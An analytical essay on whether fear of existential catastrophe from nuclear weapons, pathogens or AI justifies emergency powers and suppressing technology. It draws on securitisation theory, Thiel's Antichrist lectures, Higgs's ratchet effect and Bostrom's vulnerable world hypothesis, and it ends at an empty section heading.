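# Existential Danger as a Justification for Emergency Powers and the Suppression of Technology

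## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments have long taken extra powers in wars, epidemics and rebellions. Since the atomic bombs of 1945, politicians, scientists and campaigners have also argued for such powers on the grounds that a technology might end humanity. They have made this argument about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Critics from very different political camps reply that fear of extinction can be used to justify almost anything, and that people who accept bans, secrecy or rule by decree for the sake of survival may not get their freedoms back when the alarm is over.

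An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The part about lost prospects goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it lets both supporters and critics of emergency powers describe what they fear as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021) observe in *Democratising Risk* that, on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived well for a billion years without major technological progress would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on technology could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and presumably so could a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which some critics fear.

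Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis, with fewer checks than ordinary law requires. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that makes them available. Suppression means any measure that temporarily or permanently stops people from developing, using or publishing a technology or a piece of information. Suppression and emergency powers overlap less than the debate tends to assume. In 1976, after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon in Vietnam, governments agreed a convention against hostile uses of weather modification without using emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp think that the convention curtailed the research. Fear of sudden war justified giving the American president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, an extraordinary concentration of power that suppressed no technology.

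### Three links

The critics' warning is easier to test as three separate claims: people come to see a danger as existential, that perception leads them to accept suppression or emergency powers, and the measures outlast the reasons for them. Any of these can happen without the others. A public may believe that AI could kill everyone and still tolerate no new controls, and a government may gain powers because people are afraid and then give them up on schedule. The full warning requires all three claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. For example, if each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all three would be true about a third of the time.

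Surveys, speeches and official papers can show whether people see a danger as existential, but only if they record a belief that it threatens extinction or something near it, not just fear of a terrible event. Americans were frightened after the attacks of September 2001, for example, but hardly any of them thought that al-Qaeda would wipe out humanity.

Whether the perception of existential danger leads people to accept restrictions is a causal question. The best evidence would come from an experiment that varies the fear and keeps everything else constant. Researchers would tell one group that a technology might kill thousands and another that it might kill everyone, then ask both which restrictions they would accept. Records of debates also help if they show that the argument from extinction changed votes that other arguments had not. Warnings that led to no crackdown are evidence against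 the link, so a fair test requires researchers to collect them as carefully as they collect crackdowns. A case is harder to classify when a politician already wanted the power and used extinction as a convenient reason, because the fear helped the measure win acceptance but was not the motive for it.

To show that measures outlast their rationale, a critic needs evidence about the danger as well as the law. The evidence must establish when the danger shrank, what officials did with the power in the meantime, and whether anyone with the authority to end that power reviewed it.

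### The stomp reflex

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were insiders when their paper appeared. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Kemp had already written about the "stomp reflex" for the BBC that spring, in an article that CSER announced in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021).

Cremer and Kemp say that emergency powers are meant to protect institutions through a period of tumult by exempting the government from judicial and democratic checks. In their view, this exemption favours those already in power. It also rests on a mistaken view of how people behave, since they read research on disasters as showing that elites panic but that mass panic is a myth. The stomp reflex is the use of emergency powers to reassert authority and hide how it works. They write that "the larger the fear, the easier it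 is to justify more potent emergency powers." Because extinction is the largest fear, they call existential risk the perfect excuse for using such powers.

Cremer and Kemp's examples support this unevenly. The end of the Roman Republic, the fall of the Weimar Republic and the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, all involve emergency measures that enlarged or undermined a state. But the threats in those cases were civil strife and terrorism, so only the nuclear example can show what fear of extinction does. They argue that the prospect of thermonuclear war gave the United States a president with sole launch authority and a vast apparatus of secrecy, which was of doubtful use in stopping the spread of the weapons. This example covers one technology in one country, and military rivalry with the Soviet Union alone would explain much of the secrecy.

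These critics are open to restraining technology. They complain that colleagues dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, in favour of a delicate plan to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. They object to surveillance, secrecy and pre-emptive force when only a few people decide to use them. They worry about securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. They also worry that an aspiring autocrat could use Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention would devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance became far stronger.

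Response risk is the general term for the harm that measures against a danger may cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already includes it in its assessments. In the book edition of their paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply the term to their own field, which could recommend responses that do humanity more harm than good. They propose putting such recommendations before deliberative assemblies and ordinary citizens first.

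### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel gives a similar warning, though his background is very different. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and he invests in AI.

In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Thiel discussed Vladimir Solovyov's tale of 1900 and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*, published a few years later. In both, the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world, but neither explains how he manages it, beyond some hypnotic speeches. Thiel argued that since 1945 such a ruler would have a better method. He would talk constantly about Armageddon, meaning nuclear war, runaway AI or some other final catastrophe, and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. That promise would help a ruler far more now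 than in 1750, because the alternative is the destruction of everything. The controls would have to be imposed at the highest level of government, since no city council can settle nuclear policy, and a government that meant to stop everyone from programming an AI would have to monitor every keystroke.

Thiel offers almost no separate argument that such a regime would last, because he thinks nobody could leave a world state and no outside rival could check it.

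He repeated the case in lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and in Rome in March 2026. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and called Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". The article, from a libertarian magazine, is sympathetic to this reasoning and likens it to that of the economic historian Robert Higgs, known for the ratchet effect, in which government power grows in a crisis and then shrinks only partway back. In July 2026, Thiel and Sam Wolfe wrote an essay for the religious journal *First Things*. The passages from it translated in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) deal mostly with Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng, whose programme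 for peace among religions Thiel and Wolfe compare with the Antichrist's slogan.

Thiel does not deny that the technologies are dangerous. He told his Hoover interviewer that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but far more about the Antichrist, because nobody worries about the Antichrist. This inference is weak. Extra thought about a neglected danger may be worthwhile, but neglect is not evidence that the danger is likely.

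Cremer and Kemp would consider halting a dangerous technology, though they fear the surveillance that might come with the halt. Thiel differs from them mainly in fearing the halt itself as well, because he expects a society without growth to turn nasty and autocratic. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Thiel sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, which explains why he objects so strongly.

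The most common reply to that step concerns Thiel's money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls his Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*, is more sympathetic. He grants that technology could become an instrument of total control, but notes that Thiel helps build the surveillance systems that could sustain such a regime. In a New York Times interview, which The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reproduces in part, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist would simply use Palantir. Thiel answered that he obviously did not think that was what he was doing, then began talking about stagnation.

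Thiel's interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. Cremer and Kemp provide one check, since they come from the field he attacks and make much the same claim about fear and power. His interest matters more when judging whom he blames, though the evidence there is mixed because the lectures also condemn financial surveillance and the Patriot Act.

Other critics dispute his reading of scripture. Michaelson points out in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* that in 1 Thessalonians the words "peace and safety" are spoken by people whom the day of the Lord will catch unprepared, not by the Antichrist, and that the passage goes on to praise those who expect the end. Spadaro thinks Thiel cites the verse accurately but slants its use by turning it into distrust of every international institution. The dispute has little bearing on the political claim, because a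 method of gaining power works or fails regardless of what Paul meant. But if Michaelson is right, the verse describes false reassurance and cannot support a theory of rule by alarm.

A reply from the right, Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, asks why a ruler who had gained godlike power from technology would want to stop making more of it. Thiel's best answer is that new inventions might threaten the ruler's position. That seems fair, but it suggests that the state would keep the technology and deny it to everyone else, rather than end all science.

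At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, the National Catholic Reporter recounts, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV was in effect working for the Chinese Communists, because the pope's call to regulate AI would slow only the American side of the race. Together with his lectures, this argument rules out both national and global regulation, since in his view a national rule would hand the race to China and a global one would prepare the way for tyranny. To that extent, Lichtenberg's complaint that the theory closes the debate seems right.

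### The measures

Both versions speak of "powers" or "control" rather loosely, and the measures under those names differ a good deal in how they end.

| Measure | What happens | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | The executive declares a state of emergency and gains powers that ordinary law withholds | The declaration expires or someone revokes it, unless the executive or legislature renews it |
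| Ordinary statute passed in a crisis | Legislators change the general law, quickly and under pressure | It stays until they repeal it, unless they included a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date without renewal |
| Moratorium | Researchers, firms or governments halt an activity for a time | A date or condition arrives, or participants drop out |
| Licensing | Nobody may do the work without an official permit | It has no natural end; the conditions tighten or loosen |
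| Classification | Officials make information secret and the law punishes disclosure | An official declassifies the information, or a date for release arrives |
| Restraint on publication | A court or agency forbids a particular author or journal to publish | The order lapses, a court lifts it, or the information comes out elsewhere |

The case for classifying information or restricting its publication rests on the idea of an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A working recipe for a pathogen is the usual example. These measures are contentious because the information is true. The same page may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and outsiders cannot easily judge a secret they are not allowed to read.

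Strictly speaking, emergency powers are only those a government gains by declaring an emergency. Critics overstate the claim if they count every licensing scheme as a step towards dictatorship. Defenders are also wrong to treat the lack of a declared emergency as proof that nothing exceptional has happened, because exceptional measures can be passed as ordinary statutes, as the Patriot Act was.

### When a power outlasts its rationale

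A power can outlast its rationale by staying in force after the danger has passed, as when a wartime censor's office still opens letters in peacetime. To show this, a critic needs to date the end of both the danger and the power.

Officials can also use a power for purposes other than the one it was granted for, perhaps while the original danger is still there. In the lectures, for example, Thiel complains that the Patriot Act, a law against terrorism, helped to make it very hard for Americans to hide money and escape taxation. Evidence of such a change in purpose comes from records of how the power was used, such as warrants, prosecutions, audits and leaks.

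A legislature can also move the power into ordinary law, where it loses the emergency label and often the expiry date. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush issued an executive order authorising wiretapping without warrants. In 2008 Congress put a version of that power into statute, and PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, ran under that statute. (Cremer and Kemp trace PRISM to the Patriot Act, a common mistake.) Depending on its terms, such a law may make an abuse permanent or place a power that the president had exercised in secret under the supervision of judges.

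A measure's long duration does not by itself show that it has outlived its purpose. American law has kept information about nuclear weapons secret since 1946, and those weapons still exist. Likewise, a fire code is not obsolete just because it is eighty years old. It is more useful to compare the size of the power with the size of the danger over time. If the danger halved, did the power shrink at all? Would legislators who met today's danger for the first time adopt the measure?

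That comparison is unusually hard to make for existential risks. Dangerous knowledge does not expire, so there may never be a day, like the armistice that ends a war, when the power should lapse. Decades without a catastrophe are equally consistent with a control that worked and a danger that was never real. And the officials who judge whether the danger persists often hold both the power and, because of classification, most of the evidence. A critic will therefore usually make a stronger case by showing that officials used a power for some other purpose than by showing that it is old.

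## Political theory: how calling a threat existential can loosen the limits on government

Political scientists' closest study of how fear can loosen the limits on government is their work on securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They belonged to the Copenhagen School, a group around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Other scholars at the time wanted to extend the idea of security from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School feared that this would put the state at the centre of those problems and invite responses outside legal and political control, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

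Their main idea is that calling something a security matter is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for using words to do something rather than describe it. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding changes their marital status by saying it. Similarly, a leader who declares that something threatens our survival may change what people will let the government do about it.

Suppose a health minister tells parliament that work on a certain virus could wipe out the population, and asks for the power to close laboratories without a court order. In the theory's terms, the minister is the securitising actor. The population is the referent object, the thing that supposedly faces destruction and has a claim to survive. Parliament is the audience, and the closures are the emergency measures. If parliament accepts both the danger and the need for the power, the minister has securitised the virus.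 Otherwise, the minister has made only what the Copenhagen School calls a securitising move.

"Existential" has a broader meaning here than in the debate about extinction. A referent object can be a state, a religion, an industry or a single animal species, so the collapse of a country's steel industry might count as an existential threat. Most research in this tradition therefore concerns dangers far short of human extinction, such as terrorism. Cremer and Kemp assume that a threat to everyone would loosen the limits on government even further. They may be right, but the theory doesn't establish that, and people may find such a large and abstract danger harder to believe in.

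The theory also sets aside whether the threat is real. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel 2007) explains that Austin judged such utterances by whether they succeed, not by whether they are true, and that the Copenhagen School judges claims about security the same way. This helps to explain why governments suspend civil rights over terrorism but not over road accidents, which Critical Legal Thinking notes kill many more people each year. But it gives little help to anyone deciding what to do, because the theory could describe an asteroid on course for Earth and a witch panic in much the same terms. *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, a chapter on Just Securitization Theory, tries to supply a standard. Under that theory, a government may securitise a threat if doing so promises to be the best option for a just cause, and must do so once plausible and less harmful alternatives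 have failed.

### Where securitisation fails

According to the 1998 book, three conditions make success more likely. First, the speaker must follow the "grammar" of security by describing a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. Without a way out, the audience has nothing to approve. Second, the speaker needs authority with the audience. Third, the threat should have features that people already find alarming. Tanks on a border, for example, are easier to present as a mortal danger than a line of code is.

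The audience is probably the weakest part of the theory. Stritzel complains that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or when it has been persuaded, and he asks what happens if the securitising actor is a dictator. Secret measures raise the same difficulty in a democracy. If a president approves a weapons programme on the advice of a dozen officials, the public hasn't accepted anything, because it doesn't know about the programme. If the officials count as the audience, then the audience's consent is only a weak check on the president.

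Rita Floyd would drop the requirement that an audience approve. In her view, securitisation succeeds only if a speaker identifies a threat, the speaker or their agent then acts differently, and the speaker justifies the action by that threat. Her test is better for studying crackdowns, because researchers can observe actions and stated reasons more easily than states of mind. But it also counts cases where a politician already wanted the power and used the threat as an excuse.

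A government may win political support for a security argument but still be unable to act on it. Manakos, Carrapico and Farrand (2026) found that in the European Union's semiconductor policy, the security argument succeeded politically, but the EU's material dependence on others prevented rapid results.

The measures may also be fairly ordinary. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) argues that the European Commission used a security argument to persuade market-liberal member states to accept intervention in industry, without any change to the EU treaties. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes the language of threats from the language of risks, and finds both in American statements about AI. Talk of threats points to an adversary and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, whereas talk of risks justifies precautions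 and safety margins. Talk of risks may therefore lead to a licensing office rather than a state of emergency.

### Securing the nation or securing humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. His *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a security policy designed to protect humankind. His later dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts two ways leaders can present the same technology. In "humanity securitisation", they present the technology as a threat to the species that states must restrain together. In "national securitisation", they present a rival as a threat to the nation and say the nation must get the technology first.

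Sears finds that the great powers tend to choose the second story, because fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. The stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic interest groups on the state, and leaders' personal beliefs about the threat all affect this choice. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

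*Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) describes an earlier Copenhagen School argument that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. The paper uses "macrosecuritisation" to mean securitisation on a scale above the single state.

Sears's dissertation examines three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute by CSER researcher Haydn Belfield, gives a longer list of Sears's verdicts. According to this list, the great powers agreed to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as existential threats that demanded extraordinary action. They reached no such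 agreement on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, AI or biodiversity loss.

That is three successes and five failures, but the count depends heavily on how one classifies the cases. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, but he thinks limits on anti-ballistic missiles were one. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. The argument could also be circular, because Sears defines failure partly by whether states reduced the danger enough. To show that the national story caused the failure, a researcher must establish which story prevailed before looking at the result.

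Still, the pattern is plausible, and it matters for the critics' warning because fear of extinction may produce an arms race instead of a ban. Anyone who warns that an invention could destroy the world also tells every country's military planners how powerful it is. Suppose a country's leaders believe that a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If they are certain that a rival will build it anyway, holding back doesn't reduce that risk and leaves them at the rival's mercy. The same reasoning applies if the chance is 30%. The risk of extinction gives them a reason for restraint only if they think that their restraint might lead the rival to hold back too, or that a race would make the technology more dangerous.

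A government in such a race may take exceptional powers of secrecy and command to build the technology. That would fit Cremer and Kemp's nuclear example better than Thiel's picture of a ruler who stops all science.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why states kept the bomb as well as why they made it. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had organised their defence around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Leaders also believed that the weapons made major war less frequent, though far worse if it happened. Each generation enjoys most of that benefit and passes much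 of the risk to the next, so every government has a reason to leave the problem to its successors.

Humanity securitisation is not obviously safe either. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to Sears that someone would have to decide what "humanity" needs, probably a global security elite acting within the existing hierarchy of states. They also worry about treating risks as though they were threats. A threat is fairly direct, whereas a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible. A government that tries to protect people from every such condition has no natural place to stop, and they cite Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the extreme case. Their argument leads to the same fear of world government as Thiel's, but without his theology. According to Belfield, Sears himself wrote that his work was guilty of "papering-over difference" to create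 a single humanity.

The two kinds of security need not always conflict, since a nation cannot survive the end of the species. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, says that neglecting humanity's survival would also fatally undermine national security. But a leader can accept this and still race if the rival looks like the more immediate danger.

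### Who decides that normal rules no longer apply

Securitisation theory draws partly on an older argument, in which the German jurist Carl Schmitt is the central and most uncomfortable figure. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt used "the exception" to mean a danger so extreme that no existing rule fits it. He argued that a constitution can name who may act in such a case, but cannot specify in advance when the case has arisen or what that person will have to do. In his view, whoever makes that judgement holds the real power, whatever the constitution says about parliaments and courts.

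Schmitt raised a real problem, even though he joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of 1934. Legislators cannot describe every danger beforehand, and extinction may be the clearest case because it has never happened. But his conclusion doesn't follow. A legislature that cannot foresee a crisis can still require a second body to confirm that one exists, set a date on which the powers lapse, and allow courts to examine what officials did. These rules may fail under pressure, as any law may. The Copenhagen School replied to Schmitt by adding the role of the audience, which may refuse to recognise an exception that a leader announces.

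In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied ancient Rome and four modern states (Germany, France, Britain and the United States) and concluded that democracies cannot survive a great crisis without temporarily concentrating power. His model was the Roman dictator, whom the Senate and consuls appointed for a particular task, normally for no more than six months. Rossiter listed eleven conditions meant to make a modern equivalent safe. For example, those who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends, every grant of power should provide for its own end, and the measures should have no permanent effects.

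Rossiter recognised that the atomic bomb strained this scheme. He wrote in the book that emergency powers might become the rule rather than the exception in the atomic age, and he returned to the problem in a 1949 essay, *Constitutional Dictatorship in the Atomic Age*. His conditions assume a crisis that ends, such as a war or a rebellion, so a permanent existential risk undermines the best-known liberal defence of temporary emergency rule. One possible answer is to begin the powers only after an actual attack, but a government that fears extinction will want to act sooner.

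The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben took up Rossiter's remark about the atomic age in *State of Exception* (2003). He argued that since the First World War Western governments had made exceptional measures a normal way of governing, and that the boundary between law and its suspension had blurred. His main contemporary example was President Bush's military order of November 2001, which allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners the president suspected of terrorism. In Agamben's view, the prisoners lost any definite legal status as well as particular rights.

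Agamben is good at noticing how exceptional measures stop being called exceptions, but he tends to see exceptions everywhere. On 26 February 2020, when Italy had recorded only a few hundred cases of Covid-19, he published an essay titled *The Invention of an Epidemic*, calling the government's measures irrational and unfounded. The disease went on to kill more than 100,000 people in Italy. The government let its state of emergency expire on 31 March 2022, which is hard to explain with a theory in which exceptions always become normal.

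### Higgs's ratchet

The Copenhagen School explains how exceptional measures begin but says little about what happens to them later. Cohen (2019) makes this criticism and argues that securitisation shifts the baseline for later politics. Robert Higgs had already developed a version of that idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), his history of American government. He was thinking mainly of the two world wars and the Depression, and he divided the process into five stages.

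1. Before the crisis, government grows at some ordinary pace.
2. The crisis arrives, the public demands action, and government expands quickly.
3. The enlarged government settles in for as long as the crisis lasts.
4. The crisis ends and officials give up part of what they gained.
5. Normal life resumes, with government larger than it would have been if the crisis had never happened.

The last stage compares the size of government after the crisis with the size it would have reached without one. Suppose a government spends 10% of national income before a war, 40% during it and 15% afterwards, and that without the war it would have been spending 11% by then. The ratchet effect is four points rather than five, because government would have grown by one point anyway. Nobody can observe the 11%, so every estimate of the ratchet effect depends on a guess about what the government would have spent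 without the war.

Higgs offered several reasons why stage four is incomplete. New agencies acquire staff who know how to defend their budgets, and officials can reuse an agency's design even after closing it. The War Finance Corporation of 1918, for instance, was the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of 1932, and Eugene Meyer led both. Emergency programmes also create beneficiaries, who lobby harder than taxpayers because each beneficiary has much to lose from repeal, while the programme costs any one taxpayer little.

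Officials can also use crisis powers long after the crisis ends. They can cite court rulings that approved those powers, or apply old statutes to new problems decades later. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war with Germany, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks.

Higgs particularly stressed changes in belief. People who have lived under price controls or conscription, and seen the country survive, may stop thinking of such measures as outrageous. The next government to impose them then meets less resistance, even if it has to rebuild the whole system from nothing. He also thought that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. A government that drafts soldiers at low pay shifts much of the expense onto them, and voters hardly notice.

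Some of the American record fits Higgs's ratchet poorly. Federal spending rose from about a tenth of national output in 1940 to more than two fifths in 1944, then fell to only a little over a tenth by 1948. Higgs could reply that spending is the wrong measure, since he cared more about the range of decisions government had authority over. That is fair, but authority is much harder to measure, which makes it easier to find a ratchet wherever one looks.

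The crises Higgs studied ended, so officials had to justify keeping the powers that remained. If an existential danger never officially ends, stage four never begins, and government keeps its powers even without the mechanisms Higgs describes.

### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticized ratchet theories in a 2003 article, *Accommodating Emergencies*, and in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that interest groups and bureaucratic inertia also protect the rules that existed before a crisis, so inertia alone cannot explain why emergency powers would be easy to adopt but hard to remove. They also argue that a precedent does not bind courts forever, since later judges can distinguish or reject it.

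They also point to the long-run record. If each of the many wars and scares since 1798 had permanently reduced civil liberties, Americans should have very few left, yet their rights of speech and criminal procedure are much stronger now than they were a century ago. Some crises have expanded rights. Woodrow Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that votes for women were vital to winning the war, and the constitutional amendment followed within two years.

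Posner and Vermeule add that it may be a good sign when an emergency measure outlasts the crisis. The crisis can reveal that the old law was inadequate, and returning to it would then be a mistake. Critics who attribute every lasting measure to panic assume that the balance between liberty and security was right before the emergency.

Posner and Vermeule advise judges and legislators to defer to the executive during emergencies. The executive has more information, can act quickly and can keep secrets, while judges know less than usual about whether a measure is needed. They accept that the executive will make mistakes, but deny that courts would catch enough of them to justify the delay. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that public opinion and elections restrain presidents more than law does.

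Their objection is strong against a general ratchet, in which every crisis leaves all of government larger and everyone less free, but much weaker against a ratchet confined to one area. Speech rights may grow for a century while secrecy about one technology stays as strict as it was at the end of a war, because few voters care and the people who know enough to object are not free to speak.

The case for deference is similarly limited. It is most persuasive for a week or a year, when delay may be fatal and the courts can review the executive's actions later. Delay could do more harm when the danger is extinction than in any ordinary crisis, which favours the executive. But deference may become permanent if the danger never ends. Posner and Vermeule rely on public opinion to restrain the executive, and classification weakens that check because voters cannot easily punish a president for misusing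 a power they have never heard of.

### Mechanism and frequency

These theories describe how a warning of extinction can lead to lasting power. Each step has happened somewhere, but the theories do not show how often governments go through all of them. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, argues that securitisation describes a process but falls well short of a fully specified causal theory. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes other researchers who say it will be hard to show that one explanation is better than another until somebody specifies which audience must be persuaded.

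The cases studied are also a skewed sample. Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that scholars have generally neglected securitisations that failed, and Higgs built his theory on episodes in which American government plainly grew. Researchers who work backwards from crackdowns will usually find a frightening speech, so to estimate how often warnings lead to crackdowns, they have to start from the warnings.

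The theories differ in how long they predict the measures will last. If Higgs is right, emergency powers should shrink more slowly than the dangers that produced them and be harder to remove than ordinary policies of the same age. If Posner and Vermeule are right, these differences should disappear after accounting for measures that turned out to be useful.

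## Philosophy: whether a danger of extinction can justify suppression

Suppression may be right even if the public accepts it out of panic. The best-known philosophical argument that it sometimes would be is Nick Bostrom's. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back.

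Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have guessed the reason, and foreign scientists would have found the method anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had burned, governments might have confiscated glass, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

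### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world with three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
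- People have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is well short of an existential catastrophe, for which he defines a separate version of the hypothesis. He chose this lower threshold because he thinks a disaster of that size would already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

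Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable, and they call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating technology | An authority that can hold states to an agreement |
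| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | Global agreement, usually with ordinary enforcement after the fact |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden and fatal flaw, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution and better risk assessment, provided nobody less careful follows |

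The case for watching everyone rests almost entirely on Type 1. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance could even worsen Type 2a, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and propagandise effectively. He classes a race to build superintelligent AI as Type 2a. If he is right, a state that monitored every keystroke, as Thiel fears, would do little about such a race. That monitoring would make more sense if anyone could build a catastrophic AI at home.

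### From the hypothesis to policing and global governance

Bostrom reaches his remedies by ruling out milder ones. He says that stopping all invention is unrealistic and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as a method of enriching uranium with lasers, and slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. These measures give defences more time to develop, but they fail if defence never catches up with attack.

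Changing people's motives helps even less against Type 1, because nobody knows how many malicious people a disaster would require. As an invented example, suppose the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000, a range of five powers of ten. Halving the apocalyptic residual reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 6% of that range, so the chance of disaster falls by about six percentage points.

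That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software passes anything suspicious to an officer who can send a drone or the police. He estimates that at $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would prevent any country from opting out. Under his argument, either a treaty body or one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could provide it.

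Bostrom considers building a surveillance system before a black ball appears and leaving it mostly unused. He argues that the warning might come only hours or days ahead, whereas the system takes years to build and states may negotiate for decades.

He treats the hypothesis as one reason in favour of these powers, with a strength that depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he offers no overall verdict. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls the standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and proposes requiring several independent bodies to consent before it operates. He also says that the argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

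This last limit applies to the system's purpose, though, not its equipment. A camera that can recognise someone assembling a bomb can also recognise someone printing leaflets.

Cremer and Kemp deny that Bostrom's paper is a harmless thought experiment. They note that it appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that Bostrom promoted the idea in a TED talk that had over 2.5 million views. They have a point, since the paper also tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change may be the only general protection. But they call extreme policing his "preferred solution", which goes further than his text does. Bostrom says almost nothing about how large the downsides of such measures would be, so a government can't tell from the paper whether the protection would outweigh them.

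### A worked trade-off

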